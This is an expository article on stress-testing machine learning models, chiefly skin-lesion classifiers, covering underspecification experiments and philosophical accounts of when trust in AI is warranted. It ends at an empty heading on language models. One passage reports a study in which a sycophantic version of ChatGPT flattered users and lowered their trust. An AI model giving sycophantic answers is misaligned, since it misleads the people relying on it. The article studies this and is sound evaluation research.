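# Stress testing machine learning models with designed inputs, and how far the results justify trust

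## What a stress test is

In machine learning, a stress test is an evaluation that gives a trained model inputs designed to check one behaviour its users require. An ordinary test measures the model's average accuracy on data much like its training data. Hospitals, employers and public agencies use that average to help decide whether to rely on a model, but a model with a high average can still fail in ways that matter a great deal to the people affected. Testers use stress tests to find such failures. How much trust a pass or a failure justifies depends on what the testers required of the model and how they built the inputs.

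### Held-out tests and what they promise

A *predictor* is a trained model treated as a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis. The process that produces its training data involves, in this example, particular clinics, their cameras, their patients and their doctors' habits about what to photograph. Statisticians summarise that process as a probability distribution P over pairs of inputs and correct answers, called the *training distribution*. Developers collect a dataset from P, train the model on part of it and measure its performance on the part they held out.

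This *held-out test* estimates a quantity called the risk:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is an input from P, Y is its correct answer, ℓ is a loss (a number that grows as the output gets worse), and E is the average over everything P could produce. With the simplest loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

A hypothetical classifier labels photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Its developers test it on 1,000 held-out photographs and it gets 900 right, an accuracy of 90% and an estimated risk of 0.10. With a sample that size, chance could move the accuracy by about two percentage points either way. The developers can therefore promise that the classifier will be right about nine times in ten on future photographs from the same process. Such a promise is a *contract*, a term from research on trust in AI for an explicit statement of how a model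 should behave in a stated context.

This guarantee is narrow. It covers average performance, so it doesn't guarantee performance for any particular group of patients. It applies only to P, so it no longer applies when a clinic buys a different camera. It also doesn't cover how the classifier arrives at its answers.

### Shortcuts and distribution shift

A toy experiment shows why it matters how a model reaches its answers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters broke the link between position and shape, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned the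 objects' positions rather than their shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing on held-out pictures with that layout could not have distinguished either rule from the intended one, which was to classify by shape.

Position is a *shortcut* here, meaning a cue that predicts the answer in the available data but is not what the task is supposed to measure. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

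For the invented skin classifier, suppose doctors tend to lay a ruler beside lesions that worry them. Of the 1,000 held-out photographs, 200 show a ruler, and 180 of those show a malignant lesion. A classifier that labelled every photograph with a ruler "malignant" would be right on 90% of these 200, and the held-out test would count all 180 as successes. Real skin classifiers may also rely on cues other than the lesion. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports a unit inside one such network that responds to measurement scale bars, and the network relied on it slightly more when the answer was "melanoma". *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairer skin diagnosis, cites an earlier finding by Bissoto and colleagues that classifiers stayed accurate after the researchers removed the lesion itself from the images.

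*Distribution shift* occurs when the data a model receives in use come from a distribution other than P. A shortcut may cause few visible errors until a shift breaks the correlation it relies on. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. Shift can also reduce the accuracy of a model that takes no shortcuts, for example when a blurrier camera records less detail of the lesion.

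### Three ways to build the inputs

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a stress test as an evaluation that probes a predictor by observing its outputs on specially designed inputs. Someone first states a contract, a requirement that the held-out score leaves open, then chooses inputs that would expose a violation. The need for such tests is general because one training procedure can return many predictors with equal held-out scores but different behaviour elsewhere, a condition called underspecification. The paper distinguishes stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluations, and the skin classifier can go through all three.

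A **stratified evaluation** compares performance across subgroups. The tester picks a feature A, such as skin type, and divides the held-out set D' into strata D'_a, one for each value a of the feature. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 photographs show lighter skin and 100 show darker skin. The classifier gets 828 of the first group right (92%) and 72 of the second (72%). Together that makes 900, the same 90% as before. The overall risk is an average of the risks in the strata, weighted by their size:

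0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.10

A small stratum therefore has little influence on the overall score. A classifier that was perfect on lighter skin and wrong on every photograph of darker skin would also score 90%. Small strata also give less precise estimates. With only 100 photographs, the 72% is uncertain by about nine points either way, which is precise enough to show that there is a gap here but not to determine how wide it is.

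Real gaps are smaller than this invented one but follow the same pattern. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled published AUROC results. AUROC is the probability that a system scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. The pooled AUROC was 0.88 overall. In the six studies that reported results by skin type, it was 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin.

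The result also depends on how the tester divides the data into groups. Most studies use the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to classify how skin reacts to sunlight and which measures skin colour poorly. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, ran a melanoma classifier on benign lesions from 64 patients and grouped its scores first by Fitzpatrick type and then by the ten shades of the Monk scale. The differences between groups were larger on the Monk scale. The same classifier could therefore appear to score skin tones similarly with one set of labels but not with another.

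A **shifted evaluation** replaces P with a different distribution P' and measures average performance there. One way to get P' is to apply a transformation T, such as a blur, to every held-out input and keep the correct answers unchanged. The other is to collect new data under changed conditions. Suppose the developers of the skin classifier gather 500 photographs taken with a new camera, and the classifier gets 390 of them right, or 78%. The original 90% could not reflect this drop, because the held-out set contained no photographs from that camera. But the drop alone is not enough to conclude that the camera caused it. If the new photographs also come from a new clinic, the patients may differ as well.

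Photographing the same lesions twice removes that doubt. In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) tested Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial classifier trained on images from a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument that skin specialists use. Each of the 350 lesions had a dermatoscope image and an ordinary close-up photograph. The classifier was right on 279 of the dermatoscope images (79.7%) and 241 of the close-ups (68.9%).

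That fall of eleven points understates the change. Sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the classifier caught, fell from 88.2% to 60.5%, while specificity, the share of benign lesions that it correctly cleared, rose from 69.0% to 79.4%. It missed 8 of 106 melanomas in the dermatoscope images and 38 in the close-ups. The classifier failed a contract to work on ordinary photographs, a use its developers had not trained it for. The failure is not evidence of a shortcut, since a close-up may lack detail that any reader, human or machine, would need.

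A **contrastive evaluation** applies modifications T_1, T_2 and so on to a single input x and compares the model's outputs on the resulting versions T_j(x). For the skin classifier, the tester might compare the outputs for each photograph as taken and for a copy with a ruler added digitally. A ruler does not alter a lesion, so the contract is that the two outputs agree, which the tester can check without knowing the correct diagnosis.

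Average accuracy can completely hide this kind of failure. Suppose the test uses 100 lesions, half of them malignant. Without a ruler, the model correctly classifies 40 of the 50 malignant lesions and all 50 benign ones. With a ruler, it correctly classifies all 50 malignant lesions but only 40 of the benign ones. Accuracy is 90% both times, even though the ruler changed 20 predictions from benign to malignant.

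Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) ran this test on an earlier version of the same commercial product in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They superimposed scale bars from different manufacturers on images of 130 lesions, 107 of them benign. Without a bar, specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six bars reduced it to between 43.9% and zero, and at zero the classifier was calling every benign mole malignant. Sensitivity did not change significantly. The other two bars caused no significant loss of specificity, so a tester who had tried only those would have reported a pass. The result for one bar was a poor guide to the results for the others.

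A tester can easily paste a scale bar into an image without changing anything else, but other edits are harder to isolate. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained an image generator with a separate control for each of seven features that dermatologists look for, then used a second model to measure what each control did. Turning up pigmentation raised the measured pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it also raised another feature, a blue-whitish veil over the lesion, by 7.2. If a classifier's classification changes after such an edit, the tester cannot tell which of the two features caused the change. A contrastive test requires that T_j change only one thing, and with generated images the tester has to verify that it does.

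### Benchmarks, adversarial searches and bank tests

Three other practices resemble stress testing or share its name. A benchmark is a contest on a common dataset. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, builders may use the training part of the dataset however they like, and their models are ranked by their results on the test part. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes such contests as the dominant way of evaluating models. The top-ranked model may still break a contract that matters in a given clinic. The same data can serve as both a benchmark and a stress test. For example, many researchers use the benchmark ImageNet-C, a collection of blurred, pixelated and otherwise corrupted photographs, as a shifted evaluation.

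Testers derive the inputs of a stress test from a requirement rather than from one model's weaknesses, so they can run the same inputs on any model. An adversarial search instead starts with a particular model and looks for the input that causes its worst error, often one altered too slightly for a person to notice.

Bank stress tests assess the bank rather than the model. The Federal Reserve (2026) runs its own models on each bank's data and an imagined recession to see whether the bank would keep enough capital.

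D'Amour and colleagues also wrote that stress tests were becoming a key part of the standards of evidence in medicine, economics, public policy and epidemiology. For medicine, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) points to "external validation", a test on data from outside the setting in which the developers built the model. External validation closely resembles a shifted evaluation, and it has long had a place in the reporting guidelines STARD and TRIPOD. But a guideline for reporting such a test is a weaker standard than a rule that the model must pass one. The claim could therefore be true in all four fields if it means that researchers are expected to report stress tests, but false if it means that models must pass them.

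## When trust in a model is warranted: the account of Jacovi and colleagues

A doctor may trust a skin classifier because it passed a demanding test or because its screen looks professional. Only the test result depends on how well the classifier works. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2021) bases a set of definitions on this difference.

### Risk, contracts and warrant

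Jacovi and colleagues begin with trust between people. A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts vulnerability to what B does. Trust therefore requires a risk. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score may lose money if the score is wrong, and to trust the model, the officer must see that loss as both unwelcome and possible. Someone who already knows the answer and consults a model out of curiosity risks nothing, so their high opinion of the model is not trust. The purpose of trust is to anticipate what the trusted party will do, as when the loan officer wants to know in advance how the model will behave.

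A user who trusts a model expects it to keep a particular contract, and high overall accuracy is only one possible contract. Suppose half of all credit applicants are salaried, and a model is right about 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss, but an explanation that reveals the pattern lets a loan officer use the model for the salaried group. Jacovi and colleagues use a case of this kind to argue that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Trust also varies with context. Robert Hoffman, whom they quote, trusts his word processor with simple documents but expects it to crash on long ones.

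The definitions follow from this. A model is *trustworthy* to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A user *trusts* the model to keep the contract if the user believes that it is capable and accepts vulnerability to its actions. Either can exist without the other. The trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, which means that changing the model's capability could change the user's trust. In the notation of causal inference, with T for the capability and U for the user's trust, trust is warranted if

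U(do(T = t)) ≠ U(do(T = t′))

for some pair of levels t and t′. The "do" means that someone sets T to that level rather than merely observing it there.

The definition requires an intervention because a correlation could mislead. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better models and better interfaces, so a polished interface often accompanies an accurate model. But if the interface causes a doctor's trust, the doctor would trust the model just as much if someone ruined its accuracy. That trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and never fails. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Ghassemi and others in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

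Distrust has the same structure as trust. It is a belief that the model will not keep the contract, which is different from having no opinion, and it is warranted if the model's inability to keep the contract causes the belief. Warranted distrust is useful. For example, a clinic that knows how many melanomas Moleanalyzer pro missed in ordinary close-ups can avoid using it on those images and still consider it for dermatoscope images.

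### Reasoning and behaviour as grounds for trust

Jacovi and colleagues call trust *intrinsic* when it comes from the model's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its answers, and that process has to match the user's view of how one should reach them. Patients trust a doctor this way when the doctor cites respectable studies. A layperson can easily follow a small decision tree, but cannot gain intrinsic trust from it without some idea of how an expert would decide.

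*Extrinsic* trust comes from observed behaviour, like trust in a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Stress tests support this kind of trust because the tester sees only outputs. However, a contrastive test with rulers also gives some evidence about what the model relies on.

Users can gain extrinsic trust in three ways. They can take an expert's word, which means trusting the expert too. They can watch the model's results after deployment, which provides the most realistic evidence, but nobody controls which cases turn up. Or they can look at results on test sets, whose makers choose the examples. Researchers often regard test sets as poor imitations of real use, but Jacovi and colleagues reply that these critics are considering only one contract, high average performance after deployment. The maker of a test set can choose examples to check a different contract, for instance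 to compare a model's performance on two large groups of people of different races.

A good result supports warranted trust only if the model is trustworthy and the evaluation is too. Using data for an evaluation involves three assumptions:

- The data accurately represent their source, with correct labels.
- That source does not change much over time.
- The metric represents the contract, so that a good score implies the capability to keep it and a bad score implies the lack of it.

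For the skin classifier, wrong biopsy results would violate the assumption about the data, and a new camera would violate the assumption about change over time. Overall accuracy would be the wrong metric if the contract were equal performance across skin types. Some contracts have no single right metric. Fairness, for example, has several formal measures, and no model can satisfy all of them.

### Matching future use and excluding incapable models

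Jacovi and colleagues give two conditions for a trustworthy evaluation. The test cases should have the same distribution as the future cases in which the user will need to trust the model, and only a model capable of keeping the contract should be able to pass. These conditions are not equivalent, although Jacovi and colleagues connect them with "in other words". The difference matters for stress tests because their designers often choose inputs unlike those in ordinary use.

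Suppose that 1% of the photographs in a clinic show a ruler, always beside a benign lesion. The contract is that a ruler must not change the classification. A tester draws 1,000 photographs from exactly the distribution that the clinic will see and sets a pass mark of 88%. One classifier labels every lesion with a ruler "malignant", so it gets about 10 photographs wrong. It gets 91% of the other 990 right, for a total score of about 90%. A model that breaks the contract can therefore pass even when the test data match future use perfectly.

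Another tester takes 200 photographs of benign lesions without a ruler and pastes the clinic's ruler into a copy of each. Half of the 400 images show a ruler, compared with 1% in the clinic, so the test set is a poor match for future use. But the same classifier will fail, because it will change its answer on every lesion it had correctly called benign. Passing would show that a classifier can keep the contract, at least for this ruler and for lesions like these, but it would not be evidence of accuracy, since a program that always answered "benign" would also pass.

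The two conditions do coincide when the contract is average accuracy in future use and the sample is large enough. Jacovi and colleagues note that a test for discrimination may differ from a test of general performance, so perhaps they meant that test cases need only match the future cases that bear on the contract, such as photographs with rulers. Even then, the test with pasted rulers does not meet the requirement, because it compares two versions of one photograph and the clinic will only ever see one of them.

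A stress test must therefore be one that incapable models fail. Whether they do depends on the inputs, as the differences between scale bars in the experiment by Winkler and colleagues showed. Philosophers of science use the term *severity* for the probability that a test would have exposed a flaw if there were one.

With general-purpose models, matching future use is difficult for another reason: people decide what to use a model for after forming an opinion of it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, wrote the performance that users actually get from a model f as

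Σ_x h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if the model f answers question x correctly and 0 otherwise, and h(x|f) is the share of users' questions that are x. That share depends on f because people tend to give a model the questions they expect it to answer well.

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user asks it only arithmetic questions, so its answers are always correct. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it is good at mathematics, asks it all three kinds of question equally often, and gets a correct answer two times in three. The second model is more capable but performs worse in use. No test on a fixed set of questions could reveal this, because the second model would score at least as high as the first on any such set.

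### How users respond to evidence

The definition of warrant suggests an experiment, which Jacovi and colleagues set out in three steps:

1. Measure how much users trust the model.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle.
3. Measure trust again.

The size of the change indicates how much of the trust is warranted. The users also need something at stake, so asking volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task is not enough. In 2021 Jacovi and colleagues called such methods underdeveloped. Several later experiments have nearly followed the protocol.

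*Flattering to Deceive* (2024) compared users of standard ChatGPT with users of a version that gave sycophantic answers. In the standard group, 47 participants used the model and followed its answers in all three parts of the task, compared with 29 in the sycophantic group. Self-reported trust rose in the standard group and fell in the sycophantic group. Because changing the model changed users' trust, that trust was at least partly warranted.

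Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how far trust moves. They gave 240 people a simulated assistant for three tasks of ten trials each. It was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. In each trial the participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time. The researchers compared each change in that estimate with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes:

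Δb = (f − m) / (n + t)

In this formula, f is 1 if the assistant's latest answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the Bayesian estimate before that answer, and t is the number of answers seen so far. The person's initial belief is treated as if it were based on n earlier answers, so a larger n means a firmer belief. Someone who starts at 50% with n = 4 should move up by 10 percentage points after one correct answer. The participants moved in the right direction, but only by about half the prescribed amount.

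They also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. When the estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, the starting estimate for the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational benchmark. That is strict, because skill at one task can be reasonable evidence of skill at another. But people seem to rely on such evidence too much. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

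Vafa and colleagues studied such inferences about language models. A participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise. The predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

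The researchers also compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who required 99% confidence, because people who had seen it succeed expected too much of it elsewhere. At the 99% threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, so GPT-4 was only slightly worse than the others. The models are also several generations old, and their ranking has probably held up less well than the survey's findings about people's inferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes these inferences as anthropomorphic, because people expect of a language model what they would expect of a person.

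In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. A random draw set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it to use the tool, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance seemed worth.

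The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. A bidder who was indifferent to risk and expected the tool to succeed as often as in the demonstration would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The average bid therefore fell by 6 cents, compared with 20 cents for this benchmark. The benchmark is rough because participants wrote their own instructions for the tool and may also have doubted their own skill. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, but the difference in bids, about one cent, was not significant.

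None of these participants saw the results of a stress test. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) came closest to showing people such results in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They asked 418 people in the UK to each judge 15 predictions from a skin-lesion classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out images. Beforehand, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. The other four groups saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, one of each, or no examples.

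The warning made no significant difference to scores on a trust questionnaire at the end, once the researchers accounted for people's earlier attitudes and knowledge. Ratings of individual predictions differed between the group with the warning and the group with no examples, but the five briefings together explained only about 5% of the variation in those ratings.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the briefing, but their largest figures are weak evidence for this. The set of 15 cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust ratings and the classifier's measured performance, while the briefing explained 3%. But most of the performance measures also differed between sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same rating. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves,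 hardly more than the briefing did. Participants also never saw the correct diagnoses, so they had little chance to learn from experience how accurate the classifier was.

### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) reconstruct the argument in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. An entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have none of these, so they cannot be trustworthy. They cannot be untrustworthy either, because the concept does not apply to them, just as colour does not apply to numbers. Thomas Metzinger, who served on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". On this view, people can only rely on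 an AI system, as they rely on a seat belt.

Jacovi and colleagues agree that AI has no real intentions, but reply that people attribute intentions to it anyway and can therefore feel betrayed by it, as they would not by a broken stool. They use "reliance" only for machines to which the user attributes no intent. Oddly, this means that a doctor who thinks of a classifier as an adviser trusts it, while a colleague who thinks of it as an instrument merely relies on it, even if both act on the same outputs and run the same risks.

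Other philosophers drop the requirement of goodwill and treat trust as a rational judgement about how a system will perform. Zanotti and colleagues object that this leaves no difference between a trustworthy system and a reliable one. They propose treating trust in AI and trust between people as separate notions with a common core, and using "trustworthy AI" to capture the ethical choices people make when they design and use a system.

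Whether we say that people "trust" a model or "rely on" it makes little difference to how stress tests are interpreted. People can do either because of the model's capability or because of how its interface looks, and the three-step protocol would distinguish these causes whichever word is used. The word matters more when a company advertises a model as "trustworthy", because buyers may take it as a promise of goodwill, which no test result can support.

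### Causes, reasons and monitoring

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, object to the causal definition because trust can respond to a model's capability and still be far too high or too low. In the bidding experiment, for example, the bids responded to the tool's errors, but that does not show that 6 cents was the right response.

Ferrario and Loi therefore require trust to be justified as well as warranted. They draw on *computational reliabilism*, a theory that Juan Durán and co-authors developed. It holds that people are justified in believing the outputs of an opaque algorithm if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from validation, robustness analysis, earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. In their example, a physician who stops checking a system's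 outputs merely because a new feature displays summary statistics about its training data has warranted but unjustified trust.

Justification alone is not enough either. Suppose a doctor reads a careful test report that, through a clerical error, describes an earlier version of the classifier. The current version happens to be equally good. The doctor's belief that the current version is good is true and justified, but the doctor would have held it even if that version had been useless. Philosophers call this a Gettier case. Ferrario and Loi think such cases have little practical interest, but they could arise whenever developers update a model after someone has tested it.

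Jacovi and colleagues also connect trust to what users do. In their account, users fully trust a system when they believe it is trustworthy and therefore rely on it with little or no monitoring. For example, a physician who has used a system many times, knows its typical errors and has stopped checking its outputs fully trusts it. A colleague who shares that belief but still checks the outputs does not fully trust the system, and neither does one who skips the checks only because other doctors like it. One advantage of this account is that researchers can measure monitoring, whereas questionnaires record only what people say about their trust.

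Ferrario and Loi's account is hard to reconcile with Jacovi and colleagues' view that explanations are especially suited to producing intrinsic trust. Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who disagrees with a classifier that is more accurate, on average, than doctors of similar experience. The dermatologist looks at a map of the pixels that most influenced the prediction, finds that they lie far from the lesion, and overrules the classifier. Studying the map is a form of monitoring. It makes the doctor and the classifier more reliable as a pair, but it does not improve the classifier or give the doctor a reason to check it less. Explanations can support a patient's trust in the pair because the doctor does not trust the classifier completely and uses them to check it.

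Ferrario and Loi add that testers can establish a model's reliability without explanations. This works only if the tests would reveal the relevant flaws. A held-out test may not reveal that a model relies on rulers in skin photographs, and nobody will add a ruler to a photograph to test this unless they already suspect that rulers matter. An explanation can raise that suspicion. For example, finding a unit in the model that responds to scale bars might have done so.

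### Misplaced trust and distrust in medicine

*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* builds on the work of Jacovi and colleagues to distinguish eight cases, based on whether a person trusts or distrusts a system, whether the system is trustworthy, and whether the person's reason is good or bad.

| | Good reason | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting a trustworthy system | A regulator approved it after suitable trials | It is convenient to use |
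| Trusting an untrustworthy system | One recommendation agreed with medical guidelines | The developer marketed it aggressively |
| Distrusting a trustworthy system | One recommendation was dangerously unusual | Antisemitic beliefs about the company's head |
| Distrusting an untrustworthy system | Its training data came only from other populations | A conspiracy theory about the company's head |

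Only two of the eight are well placed: trust in the approved system and distrust of the one trained only on data from other populations. A patient who trusts a sound system for its convenience gets the same correct treatment as one who looked into its approval, but would trust an unsound system just as readily.

The hardest case for the causal definition is a user who trusts an untrustworthy system for a good reason. The paper's example is Watson for Oncology, which recommended overly aggressive treatments for cancer patients. A user might have checked one of its recommendations against the guidelines, found that they agreed, and trusted the system from then on. That trust would depend to some extent on the system's capability, because a worse system might have failed the check. But one agreement is far too little evidence for trusting the next recommendation.

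Distrust can also be reasonable before any test. Patients who know that a system's training data included nobody from their ethnic group have good reason to doubt its diagnoses. A stratified evaluation with enough patients from that group could confirm or remove that doubt.

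## Models with equal test scores and different stress results

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports experiments in which researchers, most of them at Google, trained the same models many times, changing almost nothing between runs. The resulting predictors had nearly equal held-out scores but different stress results. Developers retrain their models regularly, for example to add new data, so a clinic that chose a skin classifier for its stress results may end up using a different predictor from the one that was tested. Even if the new version has the same held-out score as the old one, it may behave differently in other respects.

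### Underspecification and failures that the data force

A *pipeline*, in the version of the study published in 2022, is the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. It searches a class F of possible predictors, such as all the settings of a neural network's weights, for one with a low risk R_P(f). Usually many predictors do about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call the set of them F*. They define "about equally" only informally, but with a small tolerance ε the set is

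F* = { f ∈ F : R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

where R_min is the lowest risk of any predictor in F. A pipeline is *underspecified* if it could return many different members of F*. This causes trouble when the members behave differently on data from other distributions, because held-out scores give the pipeline no reason to prefer one to another.

The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in the same way. It has many solutions, and the one a computer finds depends on where its search starts. A neural network's starting point depends on the *random seed*, an arbitrary number the computer uses to generate the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

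Some failures are instead *structural*, meaning that the fault improves a model's score on the held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin classifier that relied on ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the ink carries information that the rest of the image lacks. The predictor with the best held-out score therefore has to use the ink, and retraining with a new seed would not help.

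Suppose instead that the lesion alone is enough for a correct diagnosis and that a ruler beside it is an equally good cue. One training run may produce a classifier that relies on the lesion's border, and the next a classifier that relies on the ruler. F* contains a predictor that satisfies the contract, but the pipeline returns it only by luck. The developers could add a suitable requirement to the pipeline to exclude classifiers that rely on the ruler, without losing accuracy.

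Retraining helps distinguish these causes. If some retrained versions satisfy a contract and others with the same held-out score violate it, the training data did not make the failure inevitable. A failure that all versions share is harder to interpret, because every run may have learned the same easy shortcut even though a better predictor was available.

D'Amour and colleagues also prove that predictors with equal held-out scores can have very different errors on shifted inputs. They analyse a network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. As the network and the dataset grow, any two random draws of those weights lead to the same held-out error. But for a given draw, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples that predictor's error and barely affects the other's. Finding this shift requires knowing the predictor's weights, so it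 resembles an adversarial search more than a stress test. Experiments are needed to find out whether predictors also differ on inputs that matter to users.

### The retraining protocol

Nobody can list all the members of F* for a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled a few. They trained each model several times, usually changing only the seed, and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. Then they ran stress tests on every version and examined the variation in the results for three properties:

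- **Size.** They compared the spread in stress results with the spread in held-out scores, or with known differences between other models.
- **Unpredictability.** They calculated the rank correlation between held-out scores and stress results, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. With a high correlation, developers could simply choose the version with the best held-out score.
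- **Systematic character.** They checked whether the predictors really differed or whether some had merely been lucky with a few test cases.

### Everyday photographs

In the largest experiment on images, the researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard classifier, 50 times on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT, 30 times from a single pretrained version. The stress tests included ImageNet-C at its strongest level of corruption and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, followed by the standard deviation between versions in percentage points.

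| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 versions varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary photographs. Chance cannot explain this, because random errors on 50,000 images would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also did not predict which versions would do well on the corrupted images, as the confidence intervals for the correlations between the two all included zero.

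How much the seed matters depends on the decision. ResNet-50 is a poor choice for heavily pixelated images whatever the seed, because its average accuracy on them fell by 56 points. The seed also wouldn't change the choice between ResNet-50 and BiT, because BiT was more accurate on every test by far more than the spread between versions. But a researcher who changed ResNet-50 slightly, trained it once and gained three points on pixelated images could easily mistake a lucky seed for an improvement.

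The variation on ObjectNet was smaller, but for both ResNet-50 (p = 0.002) and BiT (p < 0.001) it was still larger than D'Amour and colleagues would expect if the errors fell at random among the versions. On ordinary photographs, the variation was close to what chance would produce. For BiT, the held-out score gave some indication of the result on ObjectNet (rank correlation 0.47).

Pairs of ResNet-50 models also disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. This is weaker evidence because disagreement would probably increase on any hard test. When models misclassify about three-quarters of the images, they can disagree even where both are wrong.

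### Retinas and skin

D'Amour and colleagues also tested medical models designed for real use. One detects diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The researchers fine-tuned it ten times and tested each version on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUROC varied more between versions on the new camera's 287 images than on the 3,712 images of the standard test. Smaller samples give noisier scores, but a statistical test that allowed for this still showed a difference (one-sided p = 0.007).

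Two of the ten versions also differed in *calibration*, the match between predicted risks and actual rates of disease. Their calibration was almost identical for the four familiar camera types but clearly different for the new one. A clinic with the new camera could get misleading risk estimates from one version but not the other, and it could not tell which from the standard test.

The evidence from skin images is much weaker. The researchers fine-tuned ten versions of a skin-condition classifier and compared their accuracy across Fitzpatrick skin types. For some skin types, accuracy varied more between versions than it did overall, so the accuracy gap between skin types could be larger in one version than in another. To test whether small samples explained this, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels and measured the variation again. The p-values were 0.29 for type II (437 photographs),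 0.54 for type III (2,619), 0.03 for type IV (798) and 0.42 for type V (109).

Only the result for skin type IV suggests a real effect, and four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory. The results justify checking each version's performance by skin type, but they do not establish that the seed affects that performance.

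### Gender and occupation in language models

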